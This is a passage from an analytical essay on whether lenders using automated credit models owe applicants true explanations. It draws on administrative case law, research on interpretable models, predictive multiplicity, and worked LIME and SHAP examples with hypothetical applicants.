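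The case supports the second premise, that the grounds are part of what a decision-maker does. The Commission had openly stated its real grounds, which were bad, so the case isn't about lying. The ruling also depends on who has the authority to decide. As the Supreme Court noted, an appeal court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because the appeal court can work out the law for itself. But it cannot make a policy judgement that Congress has left to an agency. Courts also uphold laws for reasons that Congress never stated, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out.

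Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Court was sending the case back just so that the Commission could use more words. He had a point, since the Commission refused the managers again and the Court let the refusal stand in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). But by then the Commission had given its own judgement about the reorganisation, which the Court could review.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is closer to Birch's letter. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that about a week after taking office he had started work on the question, with no sign that he was thinking about the Act. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale".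 Staff tried two other offices first, and the Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary personally contacted the Attorney General.

The Court held that the Secretary could lawfully ask the question, but it sent the decision back because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". The law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". This reasoning is close to the fourth premise. The false reason also had practical consequences. Within a week, the government announced a census form without the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

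Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that political opponents would routinely accuse agencies of pretext and draw courts into endless disputes about motives. The majority shared some of this concern and said judges should look into officials' thinking only when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

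The majority also said that courts may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency had other, unstated reasons. Ana's letter would meet this standard, because her missed payment was one of the lender's real reasons, while Elif's would not. But the Court's caution comes partly from its reluctance to intrude on another branch of government, and no one owes a private lender that deference.

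American employment law treats false reasons mainly as evidence of discrimination. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in most discrimination cases, the other side has to explain itself only after the person complaining offers some evidence of intentional bias. In employment cases, statistics can be enough. The employee can then argue that the employer's explanation is a pretext, or a cover for the real reason. An employer caught inventing a reason invites suspicion that the real one was illegal. This gives employers a motive to tell the truth, but it supports the argument less directly than the census case does, because the law is trying to stop the discrimination behind the false reason.

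### Reasons that arrive late

English courts are wary of reasons that a public body supplies after someone has challenged its decision. The usual authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). The applicant had moved from Greece and asked the council for housing. The council refused, saying he had made himself homeless intentionally. During the court case, an official swore that the true reasons were not the ones in its refusal letter, and suggested that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The court refused to admit the new reasons and set the decision aside.

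Here the judges refused to hear what the council presented as the truth. The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a similar outcome in a planning case. A policy allowed no more than about 12 houses, the proposal was for 25, and the council's formal reasons did not reflect the conflict. The council offered evidence that everyone on its planning committee had known about it. The parish opposing the development argued that judges should disregard this evidence, given the official records, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

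A true account can come too late to support accountability, so these cases don't refute the view that accountability requires true reasons, though they look awkward for it. A body that could change its reasons during a lawsuit would know the objections before choosing its answer, and the court would have little way of telling whether the new reasons were real or invented. The applicant would also have prepared his case against the wrong reasons.

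The rule has exceptions. The Upper Tribunal's *R (Ellis) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020) lists four legitimate uses of later reasons: clarifying the original reasons, making a fresh decision, dealing with new material, and admitting that the first decision was flawed while making a new one to the same effect. Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* reports a licensing case in which the judge accepted fuller reasons because they were genuine and consistent with the original ones.

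According to the Upper Tribunal, a court must also normally withhold a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same anyway. A public body can therefore fail in its duty to give reasons without having to change its decision. By the same logic, Elif could be entitled to a true letter even if not to a loan.

### People misreport their own reasons

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but sincerely believes she refused him because of a missed payment. Her letter gives the missed payment as the reason. Nobody will discover the real reason, and we accept the letter, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, citing the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), describe people as "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards. They recommend that, for now, the law should hold AI systems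 to a standard similar to the one it applies to people.

But we already expect people's explanations to be correct. The loan officer's letter misleads the applicant as much as a lie would, and if the truth came out, no one would say he had received the account he was owed. Her sincerity is a reason to blame her less. We accept her letter because we cannot check what her real reasons were, not because we think false reasons are good enough.

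The lender's formula is much easier to check than the Secretary of Commerce's reasons for wanting a census question, which took a lawsuit and more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to uncover. Running the formula once more shows whether Dev's postcode mattered, without intruding on anybody's private thoughts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that someone can probe a system this way without seeing its internal workings, which reduces the worry about trade secrets.

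They also want policymakers to ensure that explanations are faithful to the AI system. They suggest treating an explanation as a simple rule that predicts the system's output. A tester then compares the rule's predictions with the real outputs, both for the actual applicant and for slightly different ones. Elif's letter would fail this test, because a longer credit history would still leave her with 7 points. A regulator could require explanations to pass such tests in a certain share of cases, or only in certain settings.

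The comparison with people therefore does not excuse a false explanation of a model, but it does limit what we can expect from the human part of a decision. If a clerk has the final say, the lender can give a faithful account of the score, but only an honest and careful account of what the clerk was thinking. The comparison also suggests that a lender should say so if it cannot find out why its model refused somebody, just as we would want the loan officer to admit that she wasn't sure of her reasons.

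### Useful simplifications

Many good explanations are not strictly true. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them but still explains how gases behave in many conditions. Engineers likewise use Newton's physics, which later physics has corrected, to explain why a bridge would collapse. If a model is too complex to follow step by step, a simplified account of it may also give real understanding. If so, an argument that rules out every false account would rule out some useful explanations.

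The Cardiff post sensibly proposes that a simplification is harmless unless the missing details change the answer, in which case the explanation is false. If attraction between the molecules is crucial, the gas law might wrongly predict that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion. Similarly, suppose the lender replaced its formula with a complicated model and told applicants that each extra 10,000 euros of income adds about four points. If this is nearly right for incomes up to 60,000 euros and badly wrong above that, it is a good explanation for Ana, who earns 40,000, and a bad one for somebody who earns 90,000.

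It is hard to decide which answer must stay the same when details are left out. The post's aim is to find the best "point of intervention", meaning the change that would have led to the outcome the applicant wanted. By that test, the lender can leave out Ana's postcode, but the postcode could completely change her view of whether the lender treated her fairly. An explanation simplified for accountability has to keep whatever could change the forum's judgement, including details that make no difference to the applicant's next step.

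Vredenburgh also addresses the problem that a detailed explanation may be too hard to use, while a simple one may leave out what matters. She answers that decision-makers owe people the high-level rules, rather than a record of every step, and free expert help to understand them. She gives the example of an Australian government algorithm used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing afterwards, the algorithm would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the whole year, so any benefits claimed in the second half would look suspicious. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own files.

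That explanation was short and general, but it was true and contained the detail that mattered. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes are so complex that any simple rule describing them will be somewhat inaccurate, and that a misleading rule can give people an illusion of understanding. If the stakes are high and the process distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. She allows more abstract explanations when the process distributes benefits.

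English law also allows brief reasons. The Upper Tribunal's test requires reasons to cover only the main issues, as long as the reader can understand why the decision came out as it did. So the original claim still holds despite this objection, with the limit that the third premise needed anyway. An explanation may simplify, round off and omit details, but not in ways that could change the judgement it is meant to inform.

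### Justification instead of explanation

A more radical objection denies the second premise. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a credit applicant needs a legal justification, and that technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction". The argument relies on an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, which is how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they can make for it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them, not an account of what happened in their brain. Górski wants the same from a bank, along with the relevant terms of the contract, and thinks that the model's inner workings can remain opaque.

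Part of this argument is clearly right. Górski cites studies in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation software, such as a text with the supposedly important passages marked. Figures that describe a model overall can also mislead people about a single decision. A model might give half its weight to income overall, even though somebody's credit history decided her case.

True information can be useless in other ways too. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. The score was evidence of what had gone wrong, but Behm still did not know why employers thought the test was relevant. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have such help, and would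 need to know the employer's reasons for using the test before they could object to it.

The comparison with judges helps the objection less than it seems to. An appeal court can overlook a judge's wrong reason because it can work out for itself what the law requires. Similarly, if the law forbade loans to anyone under 18, a bank could justify refusing a 17-year-old whatever its formula had done. But no law settled whether Dev should get a loan, so the decision was at the bank's discretion. In such cases it is easy to find an acceptable reason for refusing almost anybody, as Birch does in every letter. Birch has not answered Dev by doing this, so answerability requires more than a justification.

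Some rules also restrict the grounds for a decision. A law against discrimination forbids an employer to reject people because of their race, so the employer cannot show that it obeyed the law without making a claim about why it rejected them. That claim is an explanation, and if it is false, the justification fails. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues similarly treat an explanation as part of a justification.

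Górski's position is milder than the paper's title. Górski calls for a broad right that includes both technical explanation and legal justification, and criticizes existing explanations partly because they are not always faithful to the model. Górski also suggests that a language model could write the justifications, but warns that such models may present false information as fact. A bank that used a language model this way without checking the results could efficiently produce letters like Birch's.

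Political philosophers raise a different version of the objection, in which the public needs a justification of the whole system more than anyone needs an explanation of one decision. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is suspicious even of correct counterfactual explanations. Telling parents what they must change to get their child back from the state gives them some power over the outcome, but it also gives the state more power over how they live, and they cannot question the advice. Pamuk argues that governments should justify how a system distributes benefits and burdens, using standards that citizens set politically.

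One of Pamuk's own examples shows why such justifications must give the real grounds for a decision. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke their visas. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration law, but later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Either reason might justify revoking some visas, but the public cannot judge the policy without knowing which one, if either, the department acted on. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's related argument that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. They can do neither if the government misstates the grounds for its decisions.

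Vredenburgh combines the two demands in a way that seems right for loans. She thinks people are owed the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, but not usually the motives behind a single decision. Birch does not provide even this, because the rule it cites is not the one it applies.

The justification objection therefore does not refute the second premise, but it shows that a correct explanation is only part of the answer. The lender must tell Ana that it counted both her missed payment and her postcode, and give her its reasons for counting postcodes, but it need not explain its calculations.

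## Whether an accurate model removes the need for a correct explanation

If Ana asks why the lender considers postcodes, it will probably say that they help it predict who will repay. It might add that a model that is nearly always right needs no further defence. On this view, she should ask how often the lender's predictions are right rather than how it makes them.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

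People who praise an AI system for its "precision" often mean model accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right about the world. In the narrower technical sense, precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. If a positive prediction is "this applicant will default", precision is the share of predicted defaulters who would default.

Suppose a large lender makes 100,000 decisions with a model that is 95% accurate, and refuses exactly those applicants the model expects to default. It makes 5,000 errors, which might fall like this:

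| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 3,000 | 88,000 |

The precision is 7,000 out of 9,000, or 78%, so more than a fifth of the people the lender refuses would have repaid. Another model could be just as accurate but refuse only 5,000 people, all of whom would default. Its precision would be 100%, and all its errors would be bad loans. Although the two models are equally accurate, applicants have good reason to prefer the second, and the lender may well prefer the first.

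The figure also doesn't show whose cases the model got wrong. If 10,000 of the applicants live in flagged postcodes and the model gets 3,000 of their cases wrong, it is 70% accurate for them and about 98% accurate for everyone else.

A breakdown of the lender's errors by postcode could reveal such differences without explaining any decision, although the lender can only estimate how many people it wrongly refused. This calculation therefore shows that one accuracy figure is not enough, but it does not show that explanations are the remedy. Dev still could not learn from a breakdown whether he is one of the 2,000. A correct explanation would not settle that either, but with one he would know what to dispute.

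### The outcome-based view

Several philosophers think it is acceptable to use a sufficiently reliable system without explanations, even when the stakes are high. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, interprets them as sharing an outcome-based idea of justice, in which a procedure is acceptable if it produces the right results often enough. He compares this with John Rawls's view that criminal trials can be just even though they sometimes convict innocent people.

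The idea is most attractive in medicine. Buijsman describes a 2019 argument by Alex John London. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, London would not hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, and he adds that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can interpret it, some diseases will go undiagnosed and some patients will have unnecessary tests.

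Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justification or preventing discrimination, which can be achieved in other ways. A reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. An auditor can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a hypothetical program, even if she can't follow the calculation. Under their theory, "computational reliabilism", her grounds are that developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data, its results are not an artefact of the model, it has a good record in use, and experts endorse it. This standard is stricter than requiring a good test score. As Buijsman notes,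 a program that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail it even if it did well in a test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation software would help the doctor, because she cannot follow how it works either and would need a reason to trust it too. This objection is fair for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output, but people can test those explanations against the original model. The objection does not apply to the formula that refused Ana, because the formula is itself the explanation.

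They are confident in reliable systems, but their view does not support the lender's conclusion. They hold that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but not, by itself, in acting on it. If a program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, and another may wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. The same reliable prediction can support either choice, so each doctor still has to defend hers.

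The outcome-based view is also harder to apply to loans than to diagnoses. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, but a lender cares most about bad loans, while applicants are hurt when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. Judging a model by its accuracy gives both errors equal weight, and the lender has to justify that choice about whose losses matter.

### Buijsman's reply

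Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should usually want explanations. He says high-risk systems rarely decide alone. The law often requires human oversight, so a person sees the output and makes the final decision. An accurate model therefore leads to good decisions only if that person knows when to follow it. He argues that without an explanation, people often misjudge when to follow a system and are worse at correcting its mistakes, and that explanations would help with both.

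There is good evidence that people can fail to benefit from a model's accuracy. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without advice, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate AI system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

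These results undermine the claim that only accuracy matters, but they do not yet support the case for explanations. Anyone who always followed the hotel-review system would have been right about 86% of the time, so someone who cares only about outcomes could conclude that people should leave the decisions to the system.

Buijsman admits that the direct evidence for explanations is limited. Telling people which features mattered, or what change would have altered the output, has mostly failed to improve their decisions. He points out that these people also got no better at predicting the system's outputs, and infers that the explanations had not helped them understand it. A few experiments with explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce over-reliance. In another experiment, by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations.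 Those who got no explanations relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. These results are encouraging, but they make the argument about oversight depend mostly on better explanations than developers can usually provide for opaque models.

Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant may agree with the lender about every fact and still object to its reasoning, but she has to know the reasoning to do so. Developers can also repair a system more precisely if they know why it fails. Sometimes the errors suggest the cause, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but he expects many mistakes to be subtler. This argument applies even to a lender whose formula decides without human help.

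An explanation can also reveal a fault in a model that scores well on accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient, so the network might do much worse in a hospital with different equipment. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it could stop models from working in new settings or worsen the decisions doctors and machines make together.

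An explanation may help people judge when to rely on a system even if it is incorrect, but correcting the system's mistakes requires a correct one. The silly explanations in Jacovi and Goldberg's example helped users distrust wrong outputs, but nobody could use them to repair a system. If enough people complained about the credit-history rule in Elif's letter, the lender could promise to abolish it, and the formula would still refuse the same applicants.

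Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. He then appeals to people's interest in shaping their own lives and challenging decisions, which Vredenburgh and others defend. He also looks for ways to use opaque systems without letting them make the decisions that need explaining. In one of his examples, a health insurer automatically pays any claim that a model scores highly enough. An employee examines every other claim without AI assistance, so a person can always explain a rejection.

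A lender could copy this arrangement. Gwen would get her loan automatically, and an employee would consider Dev's application afresh. Dev would get a better answer than a bare score, but it would still be incomplete, because his postcode would be the reason he needed the employee's review when Gwen, with the same income and payment record, did not.

### Explaining an opaque model with a simpler one

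Rudin wants people to understand high-stakes systems, but objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original.

Suppose the lender with 100,000 decisions explains them using a stand-in model that agrees with its real model 90% of the time. In the other 10,000 cases, the stand-in produces a different outcome, so some applicants who were refused a loan would receive an explanation of why they were approved.

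The lender could catch these cases by running both models and comparing the results. False explanations would be harder to find among the other 90,000 cases, where both models reach the same outcome, possibly for different reasons. If nearly everyone in a flagged postcode also had a short credit history, a stand-in could use credit history instead of postcodes and still give almost the same results as the lender's formula. A lender using the stand-in's explanation would then tell Elif that her credit history was too short, which is the same false reason given in her letter.

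Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have fitted COMPAS well even if COMPAS did not use race.

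Suppose the lender's real model is 95% accurate. When two yes-or-no models disagree, exactly one of them is right. At worst, the stand-in is wrong in all 10,000 disagreements, which makes it 85% accurate. At best, it is right about all 5,000 people the real model gets wrong, and wrong in the other 5,000 disagreements. In that case it is as accurate as the real model. The lender could then use it to make the decisions, and its explanations would be true.

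### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, so that the model's actual calculation can serve as the explanation. She calls it a myth that this necessarily reduces accuracy, especially for data with meaningful features, such as the answers on a loan form.

One of Cynthia Rudin's examples compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a program found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They are about as accurate as COMPAS. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of a typing error. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

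Beating COMPAS does not show that simple rules can match the best opaque models, because, as Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. Her evidence from credit is more relevant. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize.

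Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team find and fix problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, warns more generally against assuming that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability means the values behind them conflict.

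But regulated retail lenders have kept logistic regression as their standard method despite the better performance of ensembles, which combine many models, partly because people can interpret logistic regression's weights directly. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on credit data, in which ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays.

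*XNNTab* (2025) compared opaque and interpretable models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of real positives a model finds. XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of decision trees, beat the best interpretable model on six of the seven, by 0.02 or less on five and by 0.064 on the other. Logistic regression did much worse on some datasets, scoring 0.476 on one where XGBoost scored 0.942. So a lender that tried only logistic regression could greatly overestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

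Some newer interpretable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models on 55 datasets. An opaque ensemble averaged 83.3% accuracy, while three versions that predict from past cases with visible weights averaged 82.8% to 82.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it were real, half a percentage point would mean 500 more errors in 100,000 decisions. These versions are much less transparent than a three-part formula. Ana could find out which past applicants counted most in her case, but it would be hard to tell her why the model rated them as similar to her, because it compares people using long lists of numbers learned from data.

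Interpretable models have other drawbacks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods, but not opaque ones, on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, which is the lender's task, so a lender has to try several. Methods that search for especially simple models also took much longer to train. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy problems in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, although the study found no direct trade-off with accuracy.

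On tabular data, interpretable models are usually only slightly less accurate than complex ones and sometimes just as accurate, but occasionally they are substantially less accurate. A lender can find out which is true in its case by starting with simple models and measuring how much accuracy more complex ones add, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends.

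Rudin considers forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable ones. The weaker rule seems a good minimum because it also covers cases where the opaque model is slightly more accurate. In those cases, a lender would have to persuade someone else that the extra accuracy was worth losing a clear explanation.

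### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin theorizes that accurate interpretable models are common because a limited amount of data often fits many different models about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple, though she doesn't claim this is guaranteed. But having many models that fit about equally well also makes it harder to defend a particular decision by pointing to accuracy.

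*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Suppose a fourth bank, Dogwood, uses Alder's formula but ignores postcodes and instead takes 5 points off anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. Dev and Gwen have been in their jobs for eight months and Elif for six years. All three earn 30,000 euros, have no missed payments and would repay a loan.

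| Applicant | Alder | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 7, refused for his postcode | 7, refused for his new job |
| Elif | 7, refused for her postcode | 12, approved |
| Gwen | 12, approved | 7, refused for her new job |

Each bank wrongly refuses two of the three applicants. If they also make the same number of errors among their other applicants, they are equally accurate, but Elif would get a loan from only one of them. Both banks refuse Dev, but for different reasons. Birch told him that he had not been in his job long enough, which was false but would have been true if Dogwood had said it. Dev could not work out from any accuracy figure which bank's letter to believe.

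On real data, models with similar accuracy can give many people different predictions. Using ProPublica's data on COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. Across all models within that margin, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen. In their artificial example, four models are each correct for 75 of 100 people, but the predictions of any two differ for 50. For every one of the 100 people, at least one model's prediction differs from the others.

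Greater accuracy reduces disagreement between models. When two models' predictions conflict, one must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Two models that are 95% accurate can disagree about at most 10,000 of 100,000 applicants, and two that are 99% accurate about at most 2,000. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave the same patient different predictions, but that models with greater capacity did this less because they were more accurate.

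Someone who cares only about outcomes can reasonably say that a better model would fix arbitrary ones. But even perfect accuracy would not determine the reasons for a model's decisions. If everyone in a flagged postcode also had a new job, and nobody else did, Alder and Dogwood would make identical decisions on different grounds. The statistician Leo Breiman called this problem of competing explanations the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony.

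Two models can also make the same yes-or-no decisions but give different risk estimates for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with a person whose estimated risk is 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another. A lender that based its interest rates on these estimates could offer that person very different rates depending on which model it used.

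Multiplicity also weakens what the lender told Ana about postcodes. If she has been in her job for more than a year, she would score 10 at Dogwood and get the loan. She may or may not be able to have the refusal overturned on that ground. But if a formula without postcodes predicts repayment just as well, the lender needs a reason other than accuracy for choosing one that counts them.

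## How explanation methods are built and how reliable they are

Ana's lender can find out why it refused her by reading its formula. A lender with an opaque model needs software that infers the reasons from the model's behaviour. LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used methods for doing this. Nobody needs them for a three-part formula because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But Ana's case is useful for trying them out, since we already know what the formula did.

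### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Like the stand-in models that Rudin criticises, it imitates an opaque model with a simple one, but it only tries to get cases close to the applicant's right. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or the marks against an applicant.
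2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each copy.
4. Make the copies that most resemble the original count for more.
5. Find the short weighted sum of components that best matches the model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

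Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy, and π(z) is the weight given to that copy. Ω(g) penalizes complexity to keep the explanation short enough to read.

Suppose LIME has access only to whether the lender refuses Ana (1) or approves her (0), and the two components are her missed payment and her flagged postcode. Each can be kept or removed, so there are four possible copies. The table shows the best fit when the copies have equal weight, and the best fit when removing a component halves a copy's weight.

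| Marks left in the copy | Lender's decision | Fit, equal counting | Fit, near copies count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.44 |

Each mark gets a weight of 0.5 in the first fit and 0.67 in the second, so the weights depend partly on how the user defines "near". Neither fit is exact, because the lender refuses Ana only because she has both marks, and a weighted sum cannot express that. If the user applies LIME to her score instead of the decision, it recovers the six points and the five points exactly.

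Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model may not be able to explain a decision faithfully if the original model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case. They note that the user can measure how closely the simple model matches the original on the altered copies of the case and show the result with the explanation. A lender that uses LIME to write its letters should at least keep that figure on file.

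### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Shapley values, which Wells Fargo's researchers also used to choose reasons for refusals. Game theorists use Shapley values to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a person and its output for a reference.

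If the reference is an applicant with Ana's income and no marks, who scores 16, then Ana's score of 5 leaves 11 points to divide. Adding the missed payment first lowers the score from 16 to 10, and adding the postcode then lowers it to 5. Adding the postcode first lowers the score from 16 to 11, and adding the missed payment then lowers it to 5. Each mark lowers the score by the same amount in either order, so the missed payment gets −6 and the postcode gets −5. Income gets 0 because it is the same for both applicants.

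The order does matter if the lender explains its decision instead of the score. Let approval be 1 and refusal be 0. The first mark we add changes nothing, because 10 and 11 are both enough for a loan. The second mark causes the refusal, so it is assigned the full −1. Each mark comes second in one of the two orders, so its average is −½.

For any number of features n, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

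The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the user weights the copies in a particular way, which forces the fit to be exact for both the applicant and the reference. With that weighting, LIME would give each of Ana's marks exactly one half.

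The proof that SHAP assigns unique shares to features holds only after someone has decided which output to explain and what a "missing" feature means, so SHAP is more arbitrary than the proof makes it sound.

### One refusal with three main reasons

Suppose the lender compares Ana with an applicant who has no marks and earns 60,000 euros. That applicant scores 24, and Ana's lower income now accounts for eight of the 19 points between them. The lender could also compare her with the average of all its applicants. If they earn 45,000 euros and have half a missed payment on average, and a fifth live in flagged postcodes, the average score is 14. For a formula like this one, each feature's share of the difference is its weight times Ana's distance from the average.

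| Output explained | Reference | Income | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Ana's income, no marks | 0 | −6 | −5 |
| Score | 60,000 euros, no marks | −8 | −6 | −5 |
| Score | Average applicant | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Decision | Ana's income, no marks | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Decision | 60,000 euros, no marks | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ |

As in the earlier comparisons with three borderline applicants, the main reason in Ana's letter could be her missed payment, her income or her postcode, depending on a reference she never sees. The last two rows have no main reason, so the lender's software would have to break the tie.

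A lender could choose a reference that keeps postcode from ranking as the top factor, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal this. The lender should therefore have to choose the reference before it sees the applications, tell the regulator why it chose it, and state the comparison in the letter in plain words, such as "compared with an applicant on the same income with no marks against her".

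### Running the same method twice

Reliability is the extent to which an explanation method gives the same explanation for the same decision, and similar explanations for similar decisions. A method can be reliable without being faithful. For example, if a lender told every applicant that their credit history was too short when it had rejected them for other reasons, its explanations would be perfectly reliable but false.

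A method can also be right on average but unreliable. Suppose the lender explains its decision about Ana by picking one of the two orders at random. Half the time its letter would attribute the decision entirely to the missed payment, and half the time entirely to the postcode. Averaged over many runs, each factor gets one half, which is the correct Shapley value, but the single letter Ana receives will attribute everything to one factor.

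In practice, SHAP software can also give different answers depending on the samples it takes. It has to sample the possible sets of features because their number doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features have more than a million sets. It also fills in "missing" features with values from a sample of other people, known as the background.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They ran SHAP five times for the same model and person, each time with a different background of 100 people. With one type of neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top reason differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A newer sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the usual top reason kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs. A lender therefore has to test how stable the explanations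 are for its own model.

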